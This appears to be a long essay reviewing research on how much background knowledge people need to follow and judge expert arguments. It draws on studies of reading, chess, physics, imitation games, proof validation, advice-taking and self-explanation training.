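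Even if comprehension rose in a straight line with the share of a text's words that a reader knows, it would not do so with hours of study. According to counts that Ludewig and colleagues cite, the 1,000 most frequent words make up 72% of a text on average, and the next 1,000 add less than eight percentage points. Going from knowing 95% of the words to 98% takes roughly twice the vocabulary, and in Schmitt's data average comprehension rose from 61% to 68% between those levels. So if learners acquire words at a steady rate and start with the common ones, later hours of study add less and less comprehension. Technical subjects might work similarly if a few ideas turn up in most arguments, but nobody has counted ideas as linguists have counted words.

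### Knowing about baseball

Recht and Leslie reported the best-known experiment on background knowledge and reading in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988). From 624 pupils at an American middle school, they chose four groups of 16, which combined good or poor reading ability with high (above the 70th percentile) or low (below the 30th) knowledge of baseball. Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning, re-enacted it with wooden figures and then retold it. Recht and Leslie divided the text into 197 propositions and counted how many each pupil recalled.

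| Average propositions recalled | High baseball knowledge | Low baseball knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

Recht and Leslie found that poor readers who knew baseball recalled far more than good readers who did not. Reading ability had no significant effect in a combined test of all their measures, and they concluded that knowledge can compensate for weak reading.

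Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020), in *Some context on context*, reject that conclusion. They point out that failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none, and that groups of 16 are too small to detect a modest one. Recht and Leslie had also excluded poor readers with very weak vocabularies, which made the groups more alike. The averages support this criticism. Good readers recalled about 19 more propositions than poor readers with similar baseball knowledge, a gap that would be significant by the study's own measure of error if recall were the only outcome. But the gap between pupils who knew baseball and those who did not was much larger, at about 64 propositions.

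Background knowledge made a large difference in Recht and Leslie's study, but the design can't show whether there was a minimum. They left out everyone with a middling amount of knowledge, so we can't tell whether understanding rises with knowledge at a steady rate, at a changing rate or in a sudden jump. They also tested memory of a story, and remembering a story is easier than judging an argument.

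Sometimes the missing background is tiny. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn describe a 1972 experiment by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson in which students heard passages that used ordinary words but were almost impossible to follow. One passage describes sorting things into piles and warns against doing too many at once. It makes sense once the listener learns that it is about washing clothes. With another passage, students who saw a picture of the situation beforehand understood and remembered more than those who saw it afterwards or not at all.

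These students went from understanding almost nothing to understanding the passage in a few seconds, because they already knew about laundry and only needed to know that it was relevant. A listener may be just as lost in a technical talk because they lack one sentence about what the speaker is trying to do. But that sentence helps only if the listener already has the rest of the knowledge. A person who had never seen clothes washed would gain little from the title.

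### The chain calculation

A listener may only become able to follow a whole argument late in their study, even if every hour of study improves their grasp of each step. If an argument has n steps and the listener grasps each one independently with probability p, the chance of following them all is pⁿ.

| Chance of grasping each step | Chance of following all 10 | Chance of following all 100 |
|---|---|---|
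| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 80% | 11% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A listener whose chance of grasping each step of a ten-step argument rises from 50% to 80% has made a lot of progress, but still has only an 11% chance of following the whole argument. Raising the chance for each step to 99% raises the chance of following the whole to 90%. Suppose the chance for each step rises at a constant rate from zero to 100% over 1,000 hours of learning. The chance of following all ten steps would stay below 10% until hour 794 and reach 90% at hour 990, so steady learning would look like a long failure followed by sudden success.

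If learning slows down as it goes, as in the early-gains curve for p, the chance of following the entire argument still stays low for a long time, but then rises more gradually. After 200 hours, the listener grasps 63% of the steps but has only a 1% chance of following the entire argument. That chance passes 10% at about hour 316 and 90% at about hour 912.

These results assume that the steps are independent, but steps rarely are. A listener who knows statistics may grasp all ten steps of a statistical argument, while one who doesn't may grasp none. If half the audience is of each kind, the average chance of grasping a step is 50%, and so is the average chance of following the whole argument, compared with 0.1% if the steps were independent. Again, the average doesn't show how individuals differ. When p is 95%, the chance of following all ten steps can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending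 on how the failures overlap, compared with 60% under independence.

Steps can also depend on each other. For example, nobody may be able to grasp the fifth without the fourth. The multiplication still works if p is the chance of grasping a step given that the listener has grasped all the earlier ones. It gives the wrong answer if a researcher measures p by explaining the earlier steps before testing each one, and the listener then has to follow the reasoning without those explanations.

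Listeners can also sometimes repair or skip a missing step. In 2020 Laufer asked people to work out the meanings of unknown words as they read Hu and Nation's story. Webb and colleagues report that comprehension was then 81%, 82% and 81% for readers who initially knew 90%, 95% and 98% of the words. Someone following an argument might similarly work out a missing step from the steps around it, or take it on trust. When p is 90%, the chance of grasping at least nine steps out of ten is 74%, more than double the chance of grasping all ten.

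A listener can also reject an argument without following all of it. Suppose that half of all ten-step arguments contain one flaw, in a random step, and that listeners notice the flaw whenever they grasp that step. Someone who grasps 50% of the steps will catch half of the flawed arguments, despite almost never following a whole argument. Accepting an argument with confidence requires grasping more of it. If this listener finds no flaw, the chance that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 33%. For a listener who grasps 90% of the steps, it falls to 9%.

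A reader could thus need little background knowledge to find errors but a lot to rule them out. A little knowledge would be enough only for errors that fall at random, as honest mistakes might, and not for flaws that a specialist has deliberately hidden.

### Ideas that people must hold in mind together

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed from the 1980s onwards, offers one explanation of why understanding some steps can be of little use without the others. Element interactivity, a term from the theory, is the number of pieces of information a learner must consider at once because they make sense only in relation to one another. A student can learn the Spanish word for "dog" without knowing the one for "cat", but to balance a chemical equation they must track several quantities together, because changing one affects the rest.

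People can hold only a few new items in mind at once. Background knowledge gets around this limit by combining many items into one familiar unit, so an argument with eight interacting parts may overwhelm a novice but have only three parts for a specialist. This implies a threshold, because a little more background can bring the number of separate parts within the limit. The threshold should be sharp only when people can't consider the parts one at a time.

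In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) build an economic model on a similar limit and illustrate it with an investor, Mr Green. He has to realise a $400,000 capital gain either this year, when his other income is $100,000, or next year, when it will be $200,000. The ordinary tax is 30% of his other income plus 15% of the gain. The minimum tax is 25% of his other income and the gain combined, after a $100,000 exemption. Each year he pays the larger of the two.

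If he sells this year, the ordinary tax would be $90,000 and the minimum tax $100,000, so he pays $100,000 now and $60,000 next year. If he waits, he pays $30,000 now. Next year the ordinary tax would be $120,000 and the minimum tax $125,000, so he pays $125,000. Waiting therefore costs $155,000 in total, compared with $160,000 for selling now.

None of these facts is difficult, but a person can understand every one without seeing which year is better. Someone who has most of the relevant facts but leaves out the minimum tax will calculate $150,000 either way and confidently conclude that the timing doesn't matter, so what they do understand doesn't help them choose the year.

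But the problem also becomes manageable when Mr Green works in stages. He can add his income and gain, subtract the exemption, apply the rate and then remember only the result. In the model of Akerlof and colleagues, intermediate conclusions like these let a person reach answers they could not have seen all at once. Drawing these conclusions also requires suitable concepts, like "the total on which the minimum tax falls", and an expert already has many of them. Whether missing concepts create a threshold is a separate question from how much teaching can make up for them.

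The model is theoretical, and the example doesn't show that real arguments work this way. Element interactivity is also hard to measure independently of difficulty. The number of separate parts depends on what the learner already knows, so a researcher who counts them after seeing who failed can explain any result. A researcher can test the account by first measuring what learners know, then counting the parts before seeing who fails.

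### Threshold concepts

The education researchers Jan Meyer and Ray Land proposed in 2003 that some subjects contain gateway ideas, which they called threshold concepts. Learning one transforms how a student sees the subject and reveals connections between its parts. A threshold concept may be troublesome to learn, and students are unlikely to unlearn it.

A standard example is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. A student who lacks this idea can follow every sentence of an economist's argument that free parking in a city centre is expensive and still not see why. More detail about parking might not help, but understanding opportunity cost would make this argument and many others easier to follow. The proposal thus differs from a general minimum like the 59% on the ecology test, because a student could know a great deal about a subject and still lack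 the one idea needed to understand an argument.

Darrell Rowbottom and Håkan Salwén have objected that threshold concepts are poorly defined and hard to test. Much of the problem comes from words such as "probably" and "potentially" in the definition, which let a supporter call something a threshold concept even if it turns out to be easy to learn or students forget it. Rowbottom also argued that a concept may be a threshold for one person and not for another, and that having a concept is different from having an ability. If so, a test of what students can do would not directly show which concept had made the difference.

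Defenders of the idea tend to reply that the qualifications are deliberate, and that the idea is meant to help teachers discuss where students get stuck and what to spend time on. That is a reasonable defence of a teaching aid, which can be useful without sharp boundaries. But neither this defence nor a list of concepts that teachers consider important is evidence that understanding depends on a few decisive ideas.

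The stronger claim could be tested if its supporters said in advance what should happen after a student learns a particular concept. Kang, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Threshold Concepts Through Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, studied the research skills of doctoral students in biology using Bayesian knowledge tracing, which estimates from a series of performances how likely it is that a student has mastered a skill. If students who mastered one skill then regularly made rapid gains in several others, that would be evidence for a threshold. It would not be conclusive, because students who are about to improve at everything may master the easiest skill first. A stronger test would teach the supposed threshold concept to some students and an equally difficult concept to others, and compare how quickly the two groups learned the rest.

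## What can people with partial knowledge do that laypeople cannot?

Someone who knows enough to follow an argument may still be years away from being an expert. Psychologists have found that experts know more facts than beginners and also see different things in a problem. If a person can judge an expert's work without learning to see problems as the expert does, partial understanding could be easy to acquire even though expertise is not.

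### Stored patterns

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared world-class chess players with weaker but still strong ones. The best players considered the promising moves much sooner, though they did not look many more moves ahead. After five seconds, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better than a strong amateur who had studied it for fifteen minutes.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave three players, from a beginner to a master, five seconds to look at a position, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from actual games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the middle player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. Masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each group as one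 unit, so their advantage is not simply a better memory. A random board contains few such groups. In most later experiments, strong players kept some advantage on random boards, but a much smaller one than on normal boards.

A common estimate is that a master has stored about 50,000 of these patterns. No master could write out the full list, and studying it at one pattern a minute would take a beginner more than 800 hours. The beginner would still have to learn to spot each pattern at a glance. A master can name the best move and give a reason for it, such as that the black king is exposed, but to a beginner that king may look as safe as any other. Some of the master's judgment is therefore hard to pass on in words, though a beginner might still be able to check it in another way, such as by playing out the moves.

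### Principles beneath the surface

Physicists' skill is easier to put into words, because they can at least name the principles they use. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems that mentioned the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems that required the same law, such as conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. They also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30.

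In another of their studies, two physicists and two undergraduates with an A in mechanics thought aloud about how they would approach each problem. One physicist had usually thought of a possible principle after reading a fifth of the text. The undergraduates could not name a general approach to the problem, and either described how they tackled any problem or started on the equations. The physicists relied on features the text did not state, such as a clear "before" and "after", while the undergraduates relied on words in the text, such as "friction".

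When Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them decide how hard a physics problem was, the two groups chose largely the same ones. The novices noticed the right words but didn't know what followed from them. A teacher can explain in a minute that conservation of energy is useful when a process has a definite start and end and no friction, but that explanation alone may not enable a student to recognize a block falling onto a spring as such a process.

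These groups were very small, and a larger study found a less clear-cut difference. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, gave a similar task to 403 students in introductory courses, 21 graduate students and seven professors. Students in the calculus-based course put an average of 34% of the problems into groups based on the right principles, compared with 19% for students in the algebra-based course. The calculus students' results overlapped widely with those of the graduate students, who did much worse than the professors.

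So one semester seems to give many students part of an expert's way of seeing, at least within elementary mechanics. Mason and Singh tested different people at each level, so we can't tell how quickly any one student improved. Many of the calculus students were also future engineers and physicists, who may have started with a better background than a typical listener.

### Talking like a physicist

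Many people have to judge work they could not do themselves, including managers of technical projects and sports coaches who never played at a high level. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that such people rely on interactional expertise, the ability to talk and judge as a specialist does without being able to do the specialist's work. They argue that people can acquire it through conversation alone and that it can support technical judgments as good as a practitioner's. If they are right, judging doesn't require most of the skills that specialists spend years practising.

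Their best-known example is Collins himself, who studied the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. He could not do the calculations or help build the equipment. In a test reported in 2006, a specialist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another specialist answered them. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

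The test left out mathematical questions, which Collins would have failed, and someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. He had also spent years preparing. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) dates his first interviews in the field to 1972 and his deep involvement to the mid-1990s. For about the next ten years he went to nearly every conference the physicists held, and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. A physics degree and a doctorate take about as long, but he was doing sociology during those years rather than studying physics full time, so nobody knows how many hours he spent learning the physics. His case shows that someone can learn to talk like a specialist without learning to do the work, but not that they can learn it quickly.

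Collins took a harder test with eight new questions in 2015, after several years of being less involved. Three specialists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work also answered the questions. Several people marked all the answers without knowing who had written them. Each answer earned one to four points, so totals could range from 8 to 32.

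| Who marked the answers | Specialists' score | Collins's score | Other physicists' score | Social scientists' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four other specialists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins's answers almost as highly as each other's, and well above those of physicists from neighbouring fields. General training in physics was a poor substitute for contact with the specialty. The physicists from neighbouring fields had heard talks on the subject for years, and at least one had reviewed papers about it, but their answers were hardly better than the social scientists'.

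The marks that people gave are more relevant to partial understanding than the marks they received. The two social scientists who knew Collins's work could not answer the questions well, but as markers they put the specialists seven points above people like themselves. The other two social scientists saw no difference. A modest acquaintance with the field seems to have been enough to recognise good answers, though not to write them. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it rests on two markers and eight questions, and none of the wrong answers was designed to deceive. Recognising good answers was also not simply a matter of general scientific knowledge. Two physicists from another university later marked the same answers, and one clearly preferred the specialists' answers to the social scientists', but the other gave both the same score.

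### Other imitation games

Collins and his colleagues have used similar tests, which they call imitation games, with other groups. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006), people who were well immersed in a group's conversation could not be told apart from its full members, but people who were not immersed could. Colour-blind people, for instance, are immersed in this way because they grow up among people who talk about colour, and blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk about seeing. In later games, blind people passed as sighted more easily than sighted people passed as blind.

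This kind of immersion lasts a lifetime, so it reveals little about the first hundred hours. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) included a group with professional training instead. They collected descriptions of crossing a street from eight blind people and eight sighted people pretending to be blind. Then 221 judges decided whether each description was genuine. Some judges were blind, some were sighted students with little contact with blind people, and 39 were sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. The specialists had master's degrees and an average of 13 years' experience.

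The researchers measured sensitivity, or d′, which is zero for a judge who cannot tell genuine descriptions from false ones. For a judge with no bias towards either answer, the expected share of correct answers is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Judges | Sensitivity (d′) | Equivalent share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 68% |
| Sighted specialists | 0.68 | 63% |
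| Sighted students | 0.44 | 59% |

The specialists scored about halfway between the students and the blind judges, but their advantage over the students was not statistically significant. Even the students did better than chance, perhaps because the genuine descriptions were nearly twice as long on average. When blind people pretended to be sighted, sighted judges detected them more often than chance, which Arsal and colleagues had not expected. Hearing about sight all their lives had evidently not made the blind people's descriptions fully convincing.

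### Sounding right and being right

Passing an imitation game shows that someone can talk about a subject as its specialists do. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) goes further and says that interactional expertise gives enough understanding "to make sound judgements". Passing the test doesn't show this, because a person could learn which answers specialists approve of without being able to tell when the specialists are wrong.

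An argument Collins had with Barry Barish in 2000 gives some support to the stronger claim. Barish was then directing LIGO, the American project to build detectors four kilometres long. He said a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the required level, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the detector that LIGO would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that a different set-up could bring new sources of noise, though he expected them to be tedious rather than fundamental.

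Collins found a gap in an expert's argument, but he was drawing on a dissatisfied LIGO scientist's criticisms and may not have found it unaided. In his published notes on the exchange, he stops before his own question and invites readers to work out what he should say next. This exercise is a good test for anyone who has followed an explanation and feels they understand it.

His judgment was less reliable at other times. He once tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself and came to disagree with the physicists, an attempt Collins and Evans describe as "futile and, perhaps, misguided". In the 2015 test, he gave specialists low marks for their answers about why a detector might be built underground because he thought his own answer was right and theirs were wrong. After many enquiries, he learned that his answer had been correct ten years earlier, but he had missed a change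 in the physicists' understanding since then.

Some of what Collins had lost was knowledge of people. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber, whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost him most of his credibility, published a paper with new evidence for them. Collins asked physicists in the field what they thought of it and found that he was the only one who had read it. To an outsider, the paper looked like a major discovery. The physicists ignored it because of who had written it. This was a quick and effective way to judge the paper, but newcomers can't use it until they know whom to trust. By 2015 Collins knew fewer than half of the scientists whose emails he was reading, and he thought this was harder to fix than gaps in his physics, which a few phone calls could fill.

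### Finding the flaw in a proof

Mathematical proofs allow a cleaner test of judgment, since a conclusion can be true even though the argument for it is invalid. In *Proof validation in real analysis* (2005), Lara Alcock and Keith Weber showed 13 undergraduates a short argument that √n grows without limit as n increases. The argument was that √n is less than √(n + 1) because n is less than n + 1, so the sequence always increases and therefore tends to infinity.

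Every statement in the argument is true, but the last one doesn't follow from the others. The sequence 1 − 1/n also always increases but never reaches 1. Only six students rejected the proof, and only two of them had a valid reason. When the interviewer asked whether the last line followed from the earlier ones, ten rejected it.

Most of these students apparently knew enough to doubt the step but did not use that knowledge until someone told them where to look. A question that takes seconds to ask may therefore help some listeners as much as many hours of study. But the question was also a hint that something was wrong. To find out how much the students understood, an experimenter would have to ask the same question about sound steps and count how often they rejected those too.

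Annie and John Selden found a similar improvement in 2003, when eight undergraduates judged four arguments that other students had written. At first, 46% of their judgments were correct, about what guessing would give. By the end of the interview, after the undergraduates had reread the arguments and answered questions about them, 81% were correct.

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 mathematicians as they checked short proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on formulas. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between neighbouring lines, which suggests that they were searching for the unstated reason why one followed from the other. Similarly, in physics problems, beginners attended to the objects and experts to the principle. But a reader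 can start checking the links between lines as soon as someone suggests it, without the long practice needed to learn a chess master's patterns.

Knowing where to look is not always enough to judge a proof. In a 2008 study, Weber watched eight mathematicians check proofs. They sometimes tried examples, sometimes reasoned informally and sometimes proved a doubtful step themselves. A beginner can try examples, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. But constructing a missing proof requires an ability that people with partial understanding lack by definition. Judging a proof may therefore be much easier than producing one when an example can easily expose the flaw, but not when the checker has to fill a gap.

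Experts also disagree about what counts as a flaw. In 2013, Inglis, Weber and colleagues asked 109 mathematicians whether a short argument from elementary calculus was valid, and their answers were divided. Most of those who accepted the argument did not change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Some of the disagreement was probably about how much detail a proof needs, since applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument.

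### Making use of better advice

Someone who can't judge an argument may still do well by recognising who is likely to be right. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul tested this with 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon (*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, 2025). The players had eight minutes to assess ten positions. For each position, they chose one of four answers about which side was ahead and by how much. They then saw an adviser's answers and had four minutes to revise their own. In one round the adviser was an International Master, who got 75% right, and in the other it was a casual player, who got 15% right, which is worse than guessing.

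| Share of correct answers | Weaker players | Stronger players |
|---|---|---|
| Before the master's advice | 32.9% | 41.2% |
| After the master's advice | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Further gain available from using the advice well | 30.0 points | 22.0 points |

Guessing would have produced a score of 25%, and before they saw any advice, the weaker players scored only about a tenth of the way from there to 100%. Both groups gained 9.6 points from the master's answers. A layperson who copied those answers without looking at the board would have scored 75%, far more than either group.

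When players disagreed with an adviser they knew was the strong player, the weaker players kept their own answer 47% of the time, slightly less often than the stronger players, who did so 53% of the time. Ignoring him hurt the weaker players' results more because their own answers were worse. The players may have been overconfident or may have preferred to decide for themselves, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Bouacida and colleagues had not planned the calculation of the unused gains in advance, because they did not expect players to ignore so much good advice.

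Another result gives less reason to hope that partial knowledge helps people recognise a good argument. Some players were told only that the adviser was equally likely to be the strong player or the casual one. The researchers found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad, although the strong player was right five times as often as the casual one. They had 24 seconds per position and saw no reasons for the answers. They might have done better with more time and an explanation, provided the adviser was honest, but some other chess experiments use dishonest advisers.

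Complete beginners made more use of advice in a study of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate with one another and then reveal their moves at the same time. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) adapted Cicero, an AI program that plays the game very well, to suggest moves and messages to human players. In twelve games with 41 players, they randomly chose each turn what kind of advice, if any, each player received.

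Novices, who had never played before, accepted 33% of the suggested moves, while experienced players accepted 6%. In a statistical model of gains and losses on each turn, novices who received both suggested moves and suggested messages did about as well as experienced players. In five games where novices received both, one was eliminated, and in the other four the novices finished with more territory than they started with. Suggested messages alone seemed to make players do slightly worse.

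The sample was small, and the veterans' reluctance may have been partly justified, because the program sometimes recommended attacking players they wanted as allies. The novices were at least weighing the advice against other considerations, since their planned moves matched the program's suggestions less closely at the end of a turn than at the beginning. But Gu and colleagues did not test whether the novices could explain a suggested move, notice a bad one or play better once the advice stopped. A novice could have reached the veterans' level by accepting good moves at the right moments, without coming to understand Diplomacy much better.

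## How much study time can a better explanation save?

Harry Collins spent about ten years among physicists before he could talk like one. Some of that time went to ideas that are hard however they are explained, but some probably went to unexplained jargon and papers written for insiders. If poor explanation takes up much of learners' time, better explanations could make partial understanding much quicker to reach. A comprehension curve measured with today's textbooks would then partly reflect how well those textbooks explain the subject.

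### Research debt

Olah and Carter argue in *Research Debt* (2017) that much of the difficulty of reaching the frontier of a subject is removable. They compare it to climbing a mountain, and say the climb could be "massively easier" if people built staircases, meaning outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks. When an explainer doesn't do the work of making an idea understandable, every reader has to do it. Research debt is the backlog of this work, and it includes clumsy notation and ideas that even their inventors have not fully thought through.

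Writing an explanation takes the same effort however many people read it, but the total effort of understanding it grows with each reader. Olah's blog posts have over 100,000 readers on average, so saving each of them one second saves nearly 30 hours. If 100 extra hours of writing save each reader one hour, the net saving is 900 hours for a textbook with 1,000 readers, but a briefing for a single minister loses 99 hours. Many people who must judge an expert's argument are, like the minister, the only reader of the explanation they receive.

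The essay contains no measurements of how much time good explanations save. Olah and Carter also concede that refining an idea can take as much effort as discovering it. Distill, the journal that Olah and others founded to publish such work, stopped publishing in 2021, and its editors gave burnout as one of the reasons. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) expresses the hope that new interfaces and technologies will help close the gap.

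### What experts overlook

Experts may struggle to make an explanation easier because they no longer notice which steps are hard. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) compared teachers' expectations with the results of 247 ninth-graders who had finished a year of algebra. The students solved fewer than 30% of the problems written as equations, but more than 50% of those written in words. A student who can't solve 2x + 4 = 18 may still be able to work out how far a taxi went if it charges $4 plus $2 a mile and the fare is $18.

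The researchers asked teachers to rank six kinds of problem by difficulty. High-school teachers expected equations to be easier than problems in words, and their ranking was unrelated to how students had done. Middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.73. If there were no ties, their ranking put 13 of the 15 pairs of problem types in the right order.

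The two groups taught children of different ages, which might explain the gap without any blind spot. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, Nathan and Petrosino (2003) studied 48 trainee teachers. Those with more advanced mathematics were again more likely to believe that students must master equations before they can solve word problems.

Nathan and colleagues blame the same blind spot for the failure of the New Math, an American reform of the 1950s. The reform built school mathematics on set theory because mathematicians organise their subject that way. Critics also complained that nobody had prepared the teachers, so this example is less convincing than the rankings.

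Olah and Carter argue that non-experts cannot do the explaining, because it takes as deep an understanding as research does. They and Nathan could both be right. It takes an expert to know whether a simpler version is still correct, but an expert's opinion about which version is simpler is not very reliable until someone has tested it on learners.

### Asking readers to explain

If experts can't tell which steps a reader lacks, the reader may be able to supply them. In self-explanation, readers work out how each statement in a text connects to the others and to what they already know as they read.

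In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each of the 101 sentences in a textbook passage on blood circulation, while ten others read the passage twice. The passage stated the function of only half of the 22 parts it covered. The researchers thought it hopeless to fill every gap, because spelling out all the connections would make texts "ridiculously long". This makes it hard to remove all the difficulty by writing better.

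Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and by 22 among those who reread. On the harder questions, which required students to work out something the passage did not state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One such question was why a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart would make the oxygen supply less efficient. Students could look back at the text during the test, so the gains reflect more than memory, but the researchers did not ask them to find errors.

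The students who explained also studied for longer, an average of 2 hours 5 minutes compared with 1 hour 6 minutes for the rereaders. They gained about 15 points per hour, while the rereaders gained 20. On the harder questions, both groups gained about 11 points per hour. A second hour of rereading would probably have added less than the first, so explaining may still have been the better use of the extra hour, but we can't tell from this experiment.

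In a 2018 meta-analysis, Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons of this kind, with 5,917 participants in total. Prompting students to explain the material to themselves raised scores by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 71st. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists their results by what each test measured.

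| What the test measured | Comparisons | Average advantage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 6 | 0.50 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Problem solving | 14 | 0.44 |
| Transfer to new situations | 14 | 0.53 |
| Inference | 2 | 1.80 |

The highest and lowest figures come from two and three comparisons respectively, and the differences between outcomes are not significant overall. Self-explanation seems to help people apply ideas about as much as it helps them remember. There is no separate category for detecting errors.

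The extra time students spent explaining may account for part of the benefit. The advantage was 0.72 in the 16 comparisons where the students who explained took longer, and 0.41 in the five where both groups took the same time. For 47 of the 69 comparisons, the original researchers did not report enough to tell. Clearing House Unterricht also reports an advantage of 0.67 over students who got no additional explanation and 0.35 over students who got a ready-made one. So a good written explanation may provide about half of the benefit, although these figures come from different studies.

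### Learning to read a proof

Proofs are the closest this research comes to hard technical reasoning. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) reviews several disappointing attempts to present proofs more clearly. One was the structured proof, which gives the main idea first and the details afterwards. Students who read one were better at summarising the key ideas but slightly, though not significantly, worse on other questions.

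An e-Proof presents a proof on a series of slides with highlighting, arrows and recorded commentary. Students who used one remembered less than students who spent the same time with the plain text. *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014) reports that they also did worse than students who saw the proof in a lecture. The commentary may have spared the e-Proof students the effort of explaining the proof to themselves.

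Hodds and colleagues therefore tried to change how students read proofs rather than the proofs themselves. In training that took about 20 minutes, students were told to identify the key idea in each line and explain the line using earlier lines or their own knowledge. They then saw an example and practised on a proof. The researchers randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough University to do this training or read a passage on the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then studied a proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3.

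The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 on a comprehension test and the others averaged 14.2, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations. Differences in time spent studying the proof did not explain the gap. The questions ranged from the meaning of a term to whether the same method would work elsewhere.

Third-year students scored 2.9 points higher than first-years, or about 3.4 points after adjusting for the larger share of first-years who got the training. Twenty minutes of advice on how to read thus seems to have helped slightly more than two more years of a mathematics degree. But the proof required only prime numbers, divisibility and routine algebra, which all the students knew, so the extra years had little chance to help. The training would presumably do little for a first-year reading a proof that relied on third-year material.

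In a second experiment, trained students moved their eyes between the lines of a proof more often than untrained ones, as mathematicians do. In a third, 107 first-year students worked from paper booklets during ordinary lectures, with 15 minutes for the training. The advantage fell to 0.41 standard deviations immediately afterwards and was 0.35 on a different proof 20 days later. It is uncertain how well such gains last in general. *Self-Explanation, Learning, and Retention of Statistics* (Ryan and Koppenhofer, 2022) found that self-explanation helped undergraduates learn statistics but not retain it.

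None of the three experiments with proofs required students to find a flaw. Hodds and colleagues suspect that students miss errors because they read carelessly rather than because they cannot reason. This fits Alcock and Weber's finding that most students rejected a bad proof once an interviewer asked about the faulty step. The training makes readers question every line, so it doesn't show them where the error is, as the interviewer's question did. We don't yet know whether it helps them find errors. An experimenter could test this by giving trained and untrained students a mixture of sound and flawed proofs.

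### Interactive teaching and tutors

In 1998, Richard Hake compared results from 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students in total. The main test used multiple-choice questions in everyday language, with wrong answers based on common misconceptions, such as the belief that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving. Students had to reject tempting false accounts, so the test comes closer to a discrimination task than the tests of self-explanation do.

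Hake measured normalised gain, the fraction of the possible improvement in its score that a class achieves during a course. A class that starts at 40% and finishes at 55% has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, so its normalised gain is 0.25. The average was 0.23 in 14 traditional courses and 0.48 in 48 courses where students spent class time on activities and discussion that gave them immediate feedback.

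If every further course closed the same share of the remaining gap, students would need two and a half traditional courses to gain as much as they did from one interactive course. Hake's data may overstate this large saving. He relied on teachers to send him their results, and those whose new methods had failed may not have done so. Students were also not randomly assigned, and the interactive courses may have had more enthusiastic teachers or required more work outside class. In 2014, Freeman and colleagues combined studies from across science, engineering and mathematics and found that active teaching raised scores on exams and tests of concepts by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, a smaller but still substantial benefit.

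A private tutor can also find the missing step by asking the student. In 1984, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that tutored students scored two standard deviations higher than students in a conventional class. No later review has found an average close to that. In a 2011 review, Kurt VanLehn estimated the advantage of human tutoring over no tutoring at 0.79 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.76 for computer tutors that responded to each step of a student's work and 0.31 for those that responded only to the final answer.

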